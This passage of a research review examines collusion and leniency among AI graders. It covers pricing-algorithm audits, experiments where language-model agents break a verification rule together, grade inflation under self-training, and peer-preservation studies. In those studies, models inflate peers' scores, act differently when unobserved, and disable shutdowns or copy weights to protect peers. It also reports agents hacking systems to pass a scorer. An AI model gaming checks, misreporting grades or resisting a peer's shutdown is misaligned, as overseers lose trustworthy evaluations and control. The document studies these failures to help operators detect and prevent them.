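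The next test shows why the two responses look alike. Each seller's next price depends only on the last two prices, so the researchers could trace where each of the 225 situations led. In 914 pairs, all 225 led to the same resting point (a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle). Prices in those pairs would return to that point after any disturbance, whatever the cause. Calvano and colleagues had found much the same in 92% of their sessions and taken it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation.

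For comparison, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled the sellers' tables with random numbers. These untrained sellers' prices still returned to the starting point 70% of the time, compared with 99% for trained sellers. Trained sellers' prices returned faster, in about 5 rounds instead of 14, and more often settled at a high price.

They also matched each trained seller with a rival programmed to charge a cooperative price until someone undercut it, and the competitive price forever after. Within four rounds, 77% of the sellers had undercut this rival and permanently lost the high price. The test is a little unfair, since no seller had met such a rival in training, but it suggests that the sellers had not learned a general way of responding to threats. The researchers could write a working punishment strategy into the table by hand, so the table itself was not the obstacle.

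When sellers from different training runs were paired, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, an 80% drop. It fell just as far when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Sellers that had each learned to charge 1.78 with one partner could not keep that price with another.

The profit test matters most for the definition of collusion, because punishment is supposed to make price cuts unprofitable. A one-round price cut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%, close to the original result. The researchers then held one seller's strategy fixed and calculated the most profitable strategy for the other over any number of rounds. On average, this strategy earned 17.5% more than the seller's existing one. In all but one pair, at least one seller could have gained by changing its strategy.

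The difference comes from what the seller does after its first price cut. In the one-round test, it returns to its old strategy and goes through the price war. The best plan accounts for the partner's response and may keep departing from the old strategy. The sellers never found such plans because they had mostly stopped exploring, so they had little chance to learn about situations they didn't usually encounter.

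These figures seem to conflict with the 2020 paper, which reported that about half of its sessions were in equilibrium and that sellers typically gave up only 0.2% of their payoff. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% measures the gain from changing a single move. Training length may also explain part of the gap. When they retrained five pairs until their strategies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan gained 10.4%.

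The audit covers one kind of algorithm in one artificial market, with only five retrained pairs. Even so, it makes the 2020 results look less like collusion in Harrington's sense. The sellers' responses provide some enforcement, because they discourage a brief price cut, but a rival that planned further ahead could profit from breaking the pattern.

### Speed, settings and petrol stations

Q-learning is also very slow. *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer and colleagues, argues that the algorithm can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's goals. If prices changed once an hour, a million rounds would take 114 years.

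Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested a newer method that uses neural networks. When these networks learn about one price, they also adjust their estimates for similar prices, whereas Q-learning treats 1.77 and 1.78 as unrelated. Some pairs reached a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, which is still about six years at one round an hour. In 36% of simulations, the sellers' responses made one-round deviations unprofitable. After the audit, that is weaker evidence of enforcement than it once seemed, because a longer deviation might still have been profitable.

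The simulations also leave out the people who choose the settings. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats that choice as a game in which each firm's designer picks a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor. The researchers simulated all one million combinations. When each designer chose what was best for their own firm, prices were noisy and only slightly above the competitive level. Highly collusive prices required settings that no designer would have chosen alone.

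Some evidence from real markets suggests the concern extends beyond simulations. Assad and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations that had started using pricing algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that margins rose by 28% in local two-station markets when both stations used the software, and that prices did not change where a station had no local competitor. According to Frick, margins hardly changed when only one competitor used the software, and the increase where both used it took a couple of years to appear.

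This pattern is hard to explain if the software only made each station better at setting prices, because stations without a local competitor should have gained too. But margins can't show whether competitors would have punished a station that cut its prices, or whether the software had stopped trying lower prices. The simulations show that either could produce the same increase in margins.

### Sellers that are language models

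Fish and colleagues (2025) replaced the learning algorithms with language models and also found prices above the competitive level. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, then tested what happens when the sellers differ. Their market had the same costs and demand as the 2020 experiment. In each round, a language model read its costs, its discount factor, its own previous plan and up to 100 rounds of history, then chose a price and wrote down its reasons and a new plan. The model's weights did not change, so anything it learned about its rival had to come from the prompt.

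Most sellers used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a small model by current standards. The table gives the average final price over ten runs and compares it with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. "Patient" sellers had a discount factor of 0.95, and "short-sighted" sellers had one of 0.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | 0% |
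| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Two, only one of which sees the other's prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one of them a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| One patient, one frozen Q-learner | 1.51 | 2% |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | 1.51 | 3% |

Most differences weakened the effect. The exception was size: when a 32-billion-parameter model met one with 14 billion, the larger model led and the smaller one followed, and prices stayed almost as high as with two equals. (The pairs with a Q-learner and the groups of five never settled on a common price, so for them the table gives the lowest price in the last round.)

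The figures for larger groups make collusion look more fragile than it was, because the competitive price also falls as sellers are added. Under the same demand formula, it is about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Five sellers still charged about 15% more than the competitive price for five, and three sellers reached the full monopoly price of 2.00.

Keppo and colleagues also derived how poor information should affect collusion. Suppose that your rival notices a departure with probability ρ and then competes forever. For the grading game with g = 10 and l = 4, their formula says that leniency lasts only if

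δ ≥ 4 / (4 + 6ρ).

The threshold is 0.4, as before, if the partner always notices a departure, 0.57 if it notices half the time, and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. The formula assumes that the partner never sees a departure that didn't happen, so it leaves out the false alarms in Green and Porter's model. Even so, it suggests that hiding grades from just one of two graders could end their leniency, because the other could then be strict without provoking a response.

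Keppo and colleagues measured prices and did not claim to have found the mechanism. Some of the sellers' stated reasons sound like tacit collusion. One seller chose a price of 1.79 for "long-term sustainability by avoiding a potential price war". Short-sighted sellers also priced competitively, as the theory predicts. But a model's training data may include economics textbooks that discuss price wars, and a prompt that mentions discounted future profits could be enough to make the model imitate the firms they describe. A seller that keeps its price high by imitation might not punish a rival that undercuts it.

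Two patient language-model sellers also converged much faster, after 195 rounds on average, compared with hundreds of thousands for Q-learning. They started each run with no shared history, whereas the Q-learners in the audit lost most of their coordination when paired with sellers they had not trained with. Copies of the same language model may not need to train together, because they already share much of what they need to coordinate.

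A smaller set of tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, confirmed the main findings. In these tests, the sellers' behaviour also changed when the prompt included an instruction to avoid collusion. This is encouraging for operators of AI graders, who can easily add such an instruction but would still need to check that it works.

### From prices to grades

None of these sellers graded anything, but the set-up is easy to translate. The situation becomes the grades that two graders gave each other last time, and the action becomes the number of points a grader adds to what the work deserves. The payoff is the grade that its own work receives, less the expected penalty for leniency. Measured from what each grader would get if both were honest, A's payoff is

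π = y − 0.4x,

where x is the number of points A adds to B's grade and y is the number B adds to A's. If each can add only 0 or 10 points, these are the payoffs of the repeated grading game.

Graders that learn only from their own payoffs could drift into leniency by accident. Suppose A grades honestly in a week when B does too, and receives 0. Later, A adds 10 points in a week when B happens to do the same, and receives 6. A now estimates a higher payoff from leniency, even though B's grade did not depend on A's. If B has had the same experience, both may keep adding 10. Neither learns that it could have received 10 by grading honestly while the other was lenient. This requires no threats, and no memory of past grades beyond the graders' estimates.

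An operator can prevent this mistake more easily than a market regulator can. B's grade for the week does not depend on what A does that week, so the operator can tell A what each of its other choices would have earned. Honest grading always earns the most because it avoids the penalty. The same fix brought prices down to 2.13 in the study by Asker and colleagues. More simply, the operator can exclude the grades a model receives from its reward for grading. Without one of these changes, training two models on their combined results could teach them to be lenient even if neither can punish the other.

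Graders that remember past grades and care about future ones could still learn to collude. The findings about information and group size should apply to them, at least in direction. Besides hiding who gave which grade, an operator can use more graders and change the group often. In the 2020 experiment, letting another seller enter and leave at random brought the index below 0.60, the largest drop from any market change the researchers tried. Mixing models of different sizes looks less useful, because the larger and smaller language models coordinated well.

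Swapping partners might work better for graders that learned leniency together than for language models that can work it out again from a short history. But even Q-learning sellers largely returned to collusion after Calvano and colleagues gave them new partners and let them keep learning. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. An operator would therefore have to keep changing the pairs, or stop the graders from learning between changes.

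The audit's lesson about testing applies to any pair of learners. If A becomes stricter after B has been strict for one week, that could be punishment, or A might respond the same way to anything unusual. An auditor should also make B unusually lenient and see whether A's grades fall too. Longer deviations also matter, since B might lose from one strict week but gain from a well-planned series of them. Nobody can calculate the best plan exactly for language models, so an auditor can only try a range of plans and see whether B gains from any of them.

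Other findings depend on features of markets that grading lacks. A seller that cuts its price wins customers at once, so it has a strong incentive to abandon a collusive price. A grader that becomes honest only avoids a possible penalty. If checks are rare, it gains almost nothing, and even a weak threat could keep both graders lenient. Customers also limit how far sellers can go, because even a monopolist earns less if it charges too much. Only the penalty and the top of the scale limit graders. If the penalty is the same for every extra point, as in the formula above, and leniency benefits the pair at all, they do best by giving each other full marks.

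The number of possible grades may matter less than the number of prices did. In the audit, the index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.23 with 200. Calvano and colleagues found a smaller fall, to 0.70 with 100 prices, perhaps because they let their sellers train until they settled. In both cases, more prices made collusion harder largely because Q-learning has to learn about each price separately. A language model already treats 74 and 75 as nearly the same grade, so replacing a five-point scale with marks out of 100 would probably do little to prevent collusion.

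The slow learning that makes some of the market results seem remote is less reassuring for operators of graders. Two graders that exchanged a thousand grades a day, each responding to the last, would complete 50,000 rounds in 50 days. The finding about settings is also less reassuring, because competing firms have to choose their settings separately, while a single operator often configures all the graders and might tune them together for agreement or high average scores. The operator could then produce the combination of settings that competing designers would avoid, without intending the graders to collude.

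## Laboratory experiments: language models that check each other's work

The simulated sellers set prices but did not judge each other's work. The experiments closest to mutual grading use a checking game that Shi and colleagues devised, in which pairs of agents come to accept each other's work without the required log. Two follow-up papers, *PROVE* by Luo and colleagues and *Sticky Collusion* by Cahyono, changed the incentives, the partners and the models. Their results help show whether each agent is responding to its partner or only to the reward.

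### One episode of the game

Each agent starts with its own task, which might be to analyse code, extract records or search a database. In a code task, the agent reads a Python function and its specification, writes and runs tests, and records whether the function has a bug. It then retrieves its log, a list of every tool call it made and every result.

Five rounds of messages follow, with up to 200 characters in each. The complete log never fits within that limit, and a summary does not count, so the rule allows only rejection.

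After the verdicts, each agent sees its reward and a review of both verdicts. If it rejected correct work because the log was missing, it reads that it "reached the wrong verdict". Each agent then writes a private note about why it earned that reward. The note, the messages and the feedback stay in its memory. Each agent is told to maximise total reward "while complying with the current verdict policy", so the policy should take priority over reward.

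Shi and colleagues ran the game with ten models. In 93.6% of runs, both agents accepted without the log in at least one episode, though never in the first. Luo and colleagues later compared the models on ten of the task sequences. The share of episodes with mutual acceptance ranged from 14% for Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, was near the top at 82%.

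### Why accepting pays

Suppose the partner's work is correct with probability p, and the agent has no other evidence. Accepting earns 10p points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − p), so accepting earns more whenever p is above 1/2. In this game, p is about 0.87.

Each agent also earns ten points when its partner's verdict is right, so the two always receive the same total. Their average points per episode are:

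| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 17.4 each | 10.0 each |
| A rejects | 10.0 each | 2.6 each |

Here, accepting instead of rejecting brings the agent and its partner 7.4 points each, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. An agent that rejected to punish its partner would lose as much as the partner did. In the repeated grading game, by contrast, a grader lost 4 points by giving a lenient grade that helped its partner.

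One might try to fix the incentive by penalising agents that accept faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculated how large the penalty would have to be. Let a right verdict earn 1 point and a wrong one lose 1, with an extra penalty λ for accepting faulty work. The average rewards are

accept: p − (1 − p)(1 + λ)

reject: (1 − p) − p

Rejecting is better only if

λ > (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

The penalty must be more than 11 times the reward for a right verdict at p = 0.87, more than 36 times at p = 0.95, and more than 196 times at p = 0.99. As agents become more capable, faulty work becomes rarer, so the penalty for accepting it has to grow. An operator who doesn't know how often the agents are right can't tell what penalty would be enough.

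### From private notes to verdicts

The incentive is the same in every episode, yet agents follow the rule at first. They seem to learn from the feedback to break it, and the private notes show some of this learning.

In the runs that Shi and colleagues released, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Among agents that were still rejecting, 63.8% accepted in the next episode after writing such a note, compared with 11.4% after any other note. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. One agent in Luo and colleagues' own runs noted that it should read the rule "as needing sufficient evidence", and it accepted in the next episode.

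The notes may not cause the change, because an agent that writes one has also just read feedback that favours accepting. Cahyono deleted the notes from the memories of pairs that had already started accepting each other's work, and stopped the reward at the same time. The pairs still accepted in 66%, 100% or 90% of episodes, depending on the model. The behaviour mostly persisted without the notes, though they may help it form.

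### Training agents to keep to the rule

Luo and colleagues then trained Qwen3.6-27B to resist the feedback. The agents saw the same rewards and reviews as before, but training used a separate score that was hidden from them. When an agent had the complete log, a right verdict scored 1 and a wrong one −1. Without it, rejecting scored 0 and accepting scored −1 even if the work was correct, so rejecting was always the better choice.

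They also scored each step by what it led to. For example, a note received the score of the agent's next verdict, and work on the agent's own task counted as good only if the answer was correct. After 192 training runs of six episodes each, they tested the model on ten new task sequences of ten episodes. Mutual acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%. The agents solved 86.5% of their own tasks, compared with 87.0% before.

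When the message limit was long enough for the log to arrive, the retrained model still accepted 92% of the time after receiving it, so it had not simply learned to reject everything. The pressure also remained. Because the retrained agents rejected more often, they were told that a rejection was wrong more than three times as often as the original agents were. After this feedback, they wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, down from 78%. When they wrote one, they accepted in the next episode only 9% of the time, down from 72%.

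The method needs a program that can check whether the evidence arrived, and it could be adapted to a rule such as "approve the code only after the tests pass". It would be harder to use for decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether an essay deserves 75 or 90, because no simple program can check whether a grader's reasons were good enough.

### When the reward stops

Cahyono asked why agents keep accepting each other's work once they have started. Pairs of agents played for reward until they had accepted each other's work twice. Cahyono then saved each pair's history and resumed it several times, making a different change each time, to compare each pair with itself. Cahyono used 15 histories from each of three models: OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. All the tasks in the main experiment involved code, and there were only two rounds of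 messages.

The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log. In the last four rows, the reward had also stopped.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained 10-point fine | 66% | 100% | 98% |
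| 10-point fine with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| All memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never accepted each other's work in ten episodes. The reward therefore started the habit, which continued after the rewards stopped. Some agents mentioned that the rewards had stopped but still accepted the work. One Gemini agent wrote that it was "torn" now that there were no rewards, then accepted.

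To test whether agents simply repeat what they did before, Cahyono took histories from before the first mutual acceptance, when the agents had mostly been rejecting, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Almost all the agents accepted immediately, so they had not got stuck on rejecting. However, the new rule gave them a reason to change, whereas the end of the reward only removed a reason to keep accepting.

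The habit was weaker on another kind of task. In a small test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs searching databases, both agents accepted in 12 of 25 episodes after the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when they were told that it had stopped.

### Memory, new partners and a repaired channel

Wiping both agents' memories ended mutual acceptance in every model, but deleting one part of the memory usually did not. GPT-6-Luna depended most on the past messages, while DeepSeek kept accepting no matter which part was deleted.

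Cahyono also ran a small test that varied how many recent episodes five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember after the reward stopped. With two episodes of memory, mutual acceptance ended at once. With five episodes, it continued in 24% of the first five episodes and none of the next five, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. With full memory, it stayed at 72% throughout. Once these agents could no longer remember the reward, having accepted without it was apparently not enough to keep them accepting.

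Cahyono replaced a partner by wiping one agent's memory and leaving the other's intact. After the reward stopped, the agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, with the models in the same order as in the table. The agent whose memory was wiped never accepted. Q-learning sellers, by contrast, lost most of their coordination when they were paired with an unfamiliar seller.

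While the reward remained in place, mutual acceptance often returned after a newcomer joined. Within five episodes, it had occurred at least twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one new agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. All DeepSeek pairs reached this threshold in both conditions. When the newcomer was a different model, mutual acceptance returned in 69 of 90 runs.

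This doesn't necessarily mean that the experienced agents recruited the newcomers. Mutual acceptance requires both agents to accept, and one agent in each of these pairs was already willing, so it could be more common even if the newcomers behaved no differently. Only Gemini newcomers clearly accepted more often with an experienced partner, at 49% compared with 22% when both agents were new.

The most reliable remedy was to make it possible to follow the rule. Cahyono lifted the message limit, told the agents that complete logs would now fit, and planted faults in one agent's work. Its experienced partners, which had been accepting work they couldn't check, accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases. Agents with wiped memories accepted none.

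### Does anything enforce the pattern?

The payoffs make it doubtful that this is collusion in Harrington's sense. A better test is how an agent behaves when its partner stops accepting.

Luo and colleagues paired an untrained agent with a retrained one that accepted without the log in only 8.5% of its verdicts. The untrained agent did so in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with another untrained agent, a difference small enough to be chance. It could see from the reviews when its partner had wrongly rejected its work, so it had the information it needed to retaliate, but it showed little sign of doing so.

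The partner swaps in *Sticky Collusion* support the same conclusion, but those in which the reward stopped are weaker evidence than they seem. The reviews stopped too, so the experienced agent may not have known that the newcomer was rejecting its work. When rewards and reviews continued, the experienced agents accepted the work in 75%, 99% and 81% of their verdicts, although many of the newcomers' verdicts were rejections. Cahyono also told some GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner with no memory of earlier episodes. Their acceptance rate stayed at 73%, and none of the 146 reasons they gave for their verdicts mentioned the replacement. If the agents had been keeping up a bargain with the old partner, at least a few of those reasons would probably have mentioned it.

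Two further tests checked directly for favours, using ten GPT-6-Luna histories. In one, the partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked, "I accepted your last one; please accept mine." Agents that had been accepting each other's work agreed in 2 of 27 cases, compared with none of 27 for new agents. In the other, an auditor asked each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and an honest "no" took 10 points from the agent's partner. None of the 60 answers was a lie, even though 50 of these agents' 60 verdicts had been to accept.

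A few results hint at reciprocity. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often alongside a newcomer than alongside their old partner. This could be retaliation, but the newcomer's messages might also have reminded them of the rule. In the only episode where two retrained agents both accepted without the log, one had written beforehand that it might "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". This is close to the reasoning behind tacit collusion, but it is only one note.

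The fines deserve a closer look, because they change the game. Suppose that 87% of the work is correct, as before, and that only the agent that accepts pays the 10 points. The average points per episode become:

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | A gets 7.4, B gets 7.4 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A rejects | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 2.6, B gets 2.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent would gain 2.6 points by rejecting, but both do better if both accept than if both reject. In the notation of the repeated grading game, g = 7.4 and l = 2.6, so the threat of future rejections could sustain mutual acceptance if the discount factor is at least 0.35. Mutual acceptance under the fine could therefore be tacit collusion. It could equally be the same habit that persisted after the reward ended, and the agents had only four episodes to react to the fine. To find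 out, someone would have to keep the fine in place, make one agent reject, and see whether the other starts rejecting too.

### Is "collusion" still the right word?

The nine pairs that openly agreed to accept still count as explicit collusion, because explicit collusion doesn't require enforcement. For the other 36 pairs, the evidence so far suggests that both agents learned the same bad habit from the same reward.

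There is still a reasonable case for calling all of it collusion. The agents break a rule together and both gain, while whoever relies on the checks loses and has little reason to care whether a threat held the arrangement together. The agents' choices are also linked, since each gets a higher reward when its partner accepts. And a milder word might lead operators to overlook a failure that appeared in nearly every run. Luo and colleagues compare this failure with an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated coordinated through a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to make a scorer pass tasks they couldn't solve.

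The word "collusion" suggests the wrong remedies. Replacing one partner or hiding who gave which verdict could break a pattern held together by threats, but probably wouldn't do much here, because an agent with the habit keeps accepting work whoever its partner is. Repairing the message channel, wiping the memories and retraining the agents each worked. The incident at OpenAI is also a different problem, because those agents communicated and coordinated.

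### Do language models reciprocate?

Other grading schemes might reward enforcement even if the checking game doesn't. Whether graders could then collude depends partly on whether language models reciprocate at all.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 standard games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The table shows how often five of the models cooperated after their opponent cooperated in the previous round, and how often after it defected. The last column applies those rates to the repeated grading game with g = 10 and l = 4.

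| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Being lenient to it pays if δ is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | never |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | never |

The thresholds come from a simple calculation. If r is the difference between the two rates, being lenient this week raises the chance of a lenient grade next week by r. That is worth δ × r × g points and costs l, so leniency pays if

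δ ≥ l/(r × g).

A partner that always returned leniency and always punished honesty would have r = 1 and the familiar threshold of 0.4. Claude Opus 4.6 comes close to this behavior. GPT-5 Nano hardly responds to its opponent, and Llama cooperates slightly more after a defection, so neither would give a partner any reason to be lenient.

These figures are only a guide. The models were playing games with explicit payoffs, and a model that punishes defection there might not notice an unusually low grade, or might not treat it as a defection. The rates also combine results from different opponents and rounds, so two players who both tend to defect late in a game, for example, will look more reciprocal than they are.

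In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) found much less reciprocity. They paired 800 agents in a foraging task that people had already played. Each player chose one of nine locations, with larger rewards at the riskier ones. The pair then foraged at the midpoint of their choices and shared the result. Like people, the agents moved towards their partners' choices overall. But when one player moved closer, people tended to reciprocate, while the agents showed no detectable response. The estimated effect for agents was about a ninth of that for people.

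The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Every agent in the foraging study was Llama 3.3 70B, the only model that Affonso found to cooperate less after its opponent cooperated. The tasks also measure different things. In foraging, both partners share every gain and loss, so neither can punish the other without hurting itself. The foraging result is a good reason not to assume that every model reciprocates, but it is weak evidence about Claude or Gemini.

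Models that reciprocate may not respond to the chance of future rounds as the theory assumes. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which language models' cooperation hardly changed with the chance of another round, which in theory decides whether cooperation can last. A grader that behaves this way might return favours even when it is unlikely to meet its partner again, so shortening partnerships might not make its grading honest.

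Other models respond to a known ending. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Model updates can also change behaviour greatly, as when cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. An operator would need to test the particular models it uses as graders and retest them after an update.

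### Models trained on one another's grades

Apart from the retraining in *PROVE*, the language models' weights stayed fixed in all these experiments. When models train on one another's grades, any leniency could become permanent.

*CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant evidence. Its agents take turns solving a problem, criticising the solution, and scoring it from 1 to 3 in light of the criticism. A higher score gives the solver a larger reward and the critic a smaller one, so a critic gains nothing by approving every solution. The scorer earns nothing from the score it gives. Average rewards stayed around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agents improved slightly on most tests. On school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.4%.

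Xue and colleagues then removed parts of the design in experiments with two small agents. In one version without a scorer, the critics' verdicts set the solver's reward, and critics received higher rewards when their verdicts were consistent with one another. Average rewards rose from about 0.8 towards 1.0 as the agents came to support every solution, but their test results fell below those of untrained agents.

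This resembles the peer prediction equilibrium in which graders accept everything. A critic that turned strict would have become inconsistent with the rest and lost reward under the training scheme, so neither agent needed to punish the other.

In the other version, the agents scored solutions directly, without a critic. Rewards fell over time, and Xue and colleagues concluded that the graders had become stricter. Test results were again worse than before training, so weaker solutions may explain part of the fall. Either way, training on mutual grades doesn't always inflate them, and the inflation appeared when graders were rewarded for agreeing.

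The effect of a biased grader also depends on how training uses the grades. The panel method of Hernandez and colleagues adds up marks from 1 to 5 for five qualities, then uses the averaged totals to pick the best and worst answers to each question. A grader that leniently added two points to every total would not change which answers were picked, but one that favoured a particular model could.

Inflation can be severe when a model trains on its own grades. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) used one model to answer prompts and check the answers against a list of requirements. The model could raise its reward by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient checker. It drifted towards approving everything, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1%. To prevent this, they trained the checker on examples with known verdicts and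 penalised it for approving too much. Two graders that share weights would face the same problem, even if each graded only the other.

Africa and Ting (2025) separated the effect of the reward from ordinary overconfidence in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* When a model's own grade was its reward, its grades for summaries exceeded a reference-based score by 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model graded itself in the same way but the grade didn't affect its reward, the gap was still 0.55. The reference score measures overlap with a single summary, so even a good summary can score badly. The difference between the two gaps, 0.37, is therefore a better estimate of how much the reward inflated the grades than the full 0.92.

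Grades can also rise when the grader doesn't change. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small model on its own verdicts about mathematics answers, with its reasoning suppressed to keep accuracy low. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while only about 20% were correct. Zhou then gave the new answers to the original, untrained grader. In a smaller sample, it accepted 89% of the wrong answers, compared with 65% of those written before training, so the model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right.

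Graders from other model families also accepted many wrong answers, so using another developer's model as the grader would not have solved the problem. Even when three graders from different families all had to accept an answer, 55% of the wrong ones passed. Making the grader commit to its own answer before judging the one it was given cut the share of wrong answers it accepted from 71.9% to 1.2%.

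## Leniency without a deal: loyalty to peers, family favouritism and shared errors

Most of the agents in these experiments gained something by being lenient. Graders can also inflate grades when they gain nothing from it and the model they are grading has done nothing to encourage it. A grader may protect another model from the consequences of a low grade, prefer writing that resembles its own, or overlook mistakes it would have made itself. If two models do any of these when grading each other, their grades may look much as they would under collusion.

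### Protecting another model from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on routine office tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown if done honestly. Each model worked as an agent at a fictional company and learned from company documents what would happen to the other model, which the researchers call its peer.

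A follow-up by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, describes the scenarios in detail. In one, the model writes a report on the peer's finances and gives the peer an A, B or C. The company shuts down any agent that gets a C, which is the grade this peer's finances deserve. In another, the model scores 20 of the peer's answers to questions in subjects such as maths and science, then reports the average. The company shuts down any agent that averages below 80%, and an honest score would fall below that.

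In a third scenario, the model must carry out the shutdown itself, and the company tells it either that people will review its decisions or that nobody will. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that some graders scored accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought nobody was. The remaining scenarios test whether the model will take bolder steps, such as disabling the shutdown mechanism or copying the peer's weights to another server.

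Before grading, the model reads a summary of 47 rounds of games that it supposedly played with the peer. A good peer has a trust score of 9.5 out of 10, a neutral peer 5.2 and a bad peer 2.1. In the prisoner's dilemma, for instance, both players cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds if the peer was good, 7 if it was neutral and 2 if it was bad.

Some graders are generous whatever the consequences, so the researchers also ran the grading tasks without mentioning shutdown. If a model lifts its peer over the threshold in 30 of 100 runs when a low score means shutdown, and in 10 of 100 when shutdown isn't mentioned, its inflation rate is the difference, 20 percentage points.

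All eight models protected their peers in some way. "The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune. The models protected even uncooperative peers, but they did more for cooperative ones, with rates of up to 99%. That is the highest rate for any of the behaviours, which include copying weights, so it should not be read as the rate at which models inflate grades.

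*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* gave four models a series of shutdown decisions and sorted the models by whether they overrode the shutdown, refused on principle or complied. When a peer was present, the share of runs in which GPT-4o protected itself from shutdown rose from 1% to 43%, and Gemini 3 Flash's share rose from 2% to 83%.

An independent team repeated the main experiments with five of the eight models, running each combination of model, scenario and history 50 times. The team confirmed that, in most scenarios, models protect their peers and do more for cooperative ones. The size of the effect is less certain. Results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same settings, their results also differed from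 their earlier ones, perhaps because Google had changed something in the meantime.

The team then replaced the peer with a human employee whom the company would fire for a low score. Across four models, the graders protected the human about as much as the AI, so special loyalty to other machines is unlikely to explain their leniency. They may be reluctant to give a grade that seriously harms someone they have worked with. The graders in *Context Over Content* likewise became slightly more lenient when they knew their verdicts had consequences.

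If graders protect peers from being dropped, grades would cluster just above the threshold. Suppose a league drops any model that averages below 80. A protective grader might give 81 to work that deserves 74, but it has no reason to raise a 90. Two weak models might then raise each other to 81 while strong models receive honest grades. This pattern looks suspicious because the models nearest the threshold also have the most to gain from a deal. An operator can remove much of the incentive to protect peers by not telling graders what happens to a model that scores badly.

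### Does favouring a past cooperator count as reciprocity?

The extra protection for cooperative peers looks like reciprocity. In one run from the follow-up, Gemini 3.1 Pro was supposed to move recent files off a server before the server closed and leave the older ones behind, including the peer's weights. It changed the date on the weights so that they would count as recent. In its final report, it cited the "high trust score and long-term cooperative relationship" between the two agents.

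The history could also make a grader lenient for reasons other than reciprocity. A peer that cooperated in 14 of 15 rounds may seem like a reliable product that the company would be wrong to retire. A grader that has just read "9.5 / 10" may also score higher, as people often do after seeing a high number. An experimenter could test for these effects by telling the grader that the peer had cooperated with some other agent. If the grader protected the peer just as much, it would be responding to the peer's reputation or to the number, since it would have no favour to return.

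Even if this is reciprocity, nothing in the experiment enforces it, because the peer never grades the model in return and cannot punish it for being honest. The researchers chose games unrelated to the grading task so that the model would have less reason to think the peer mattered to its future work.

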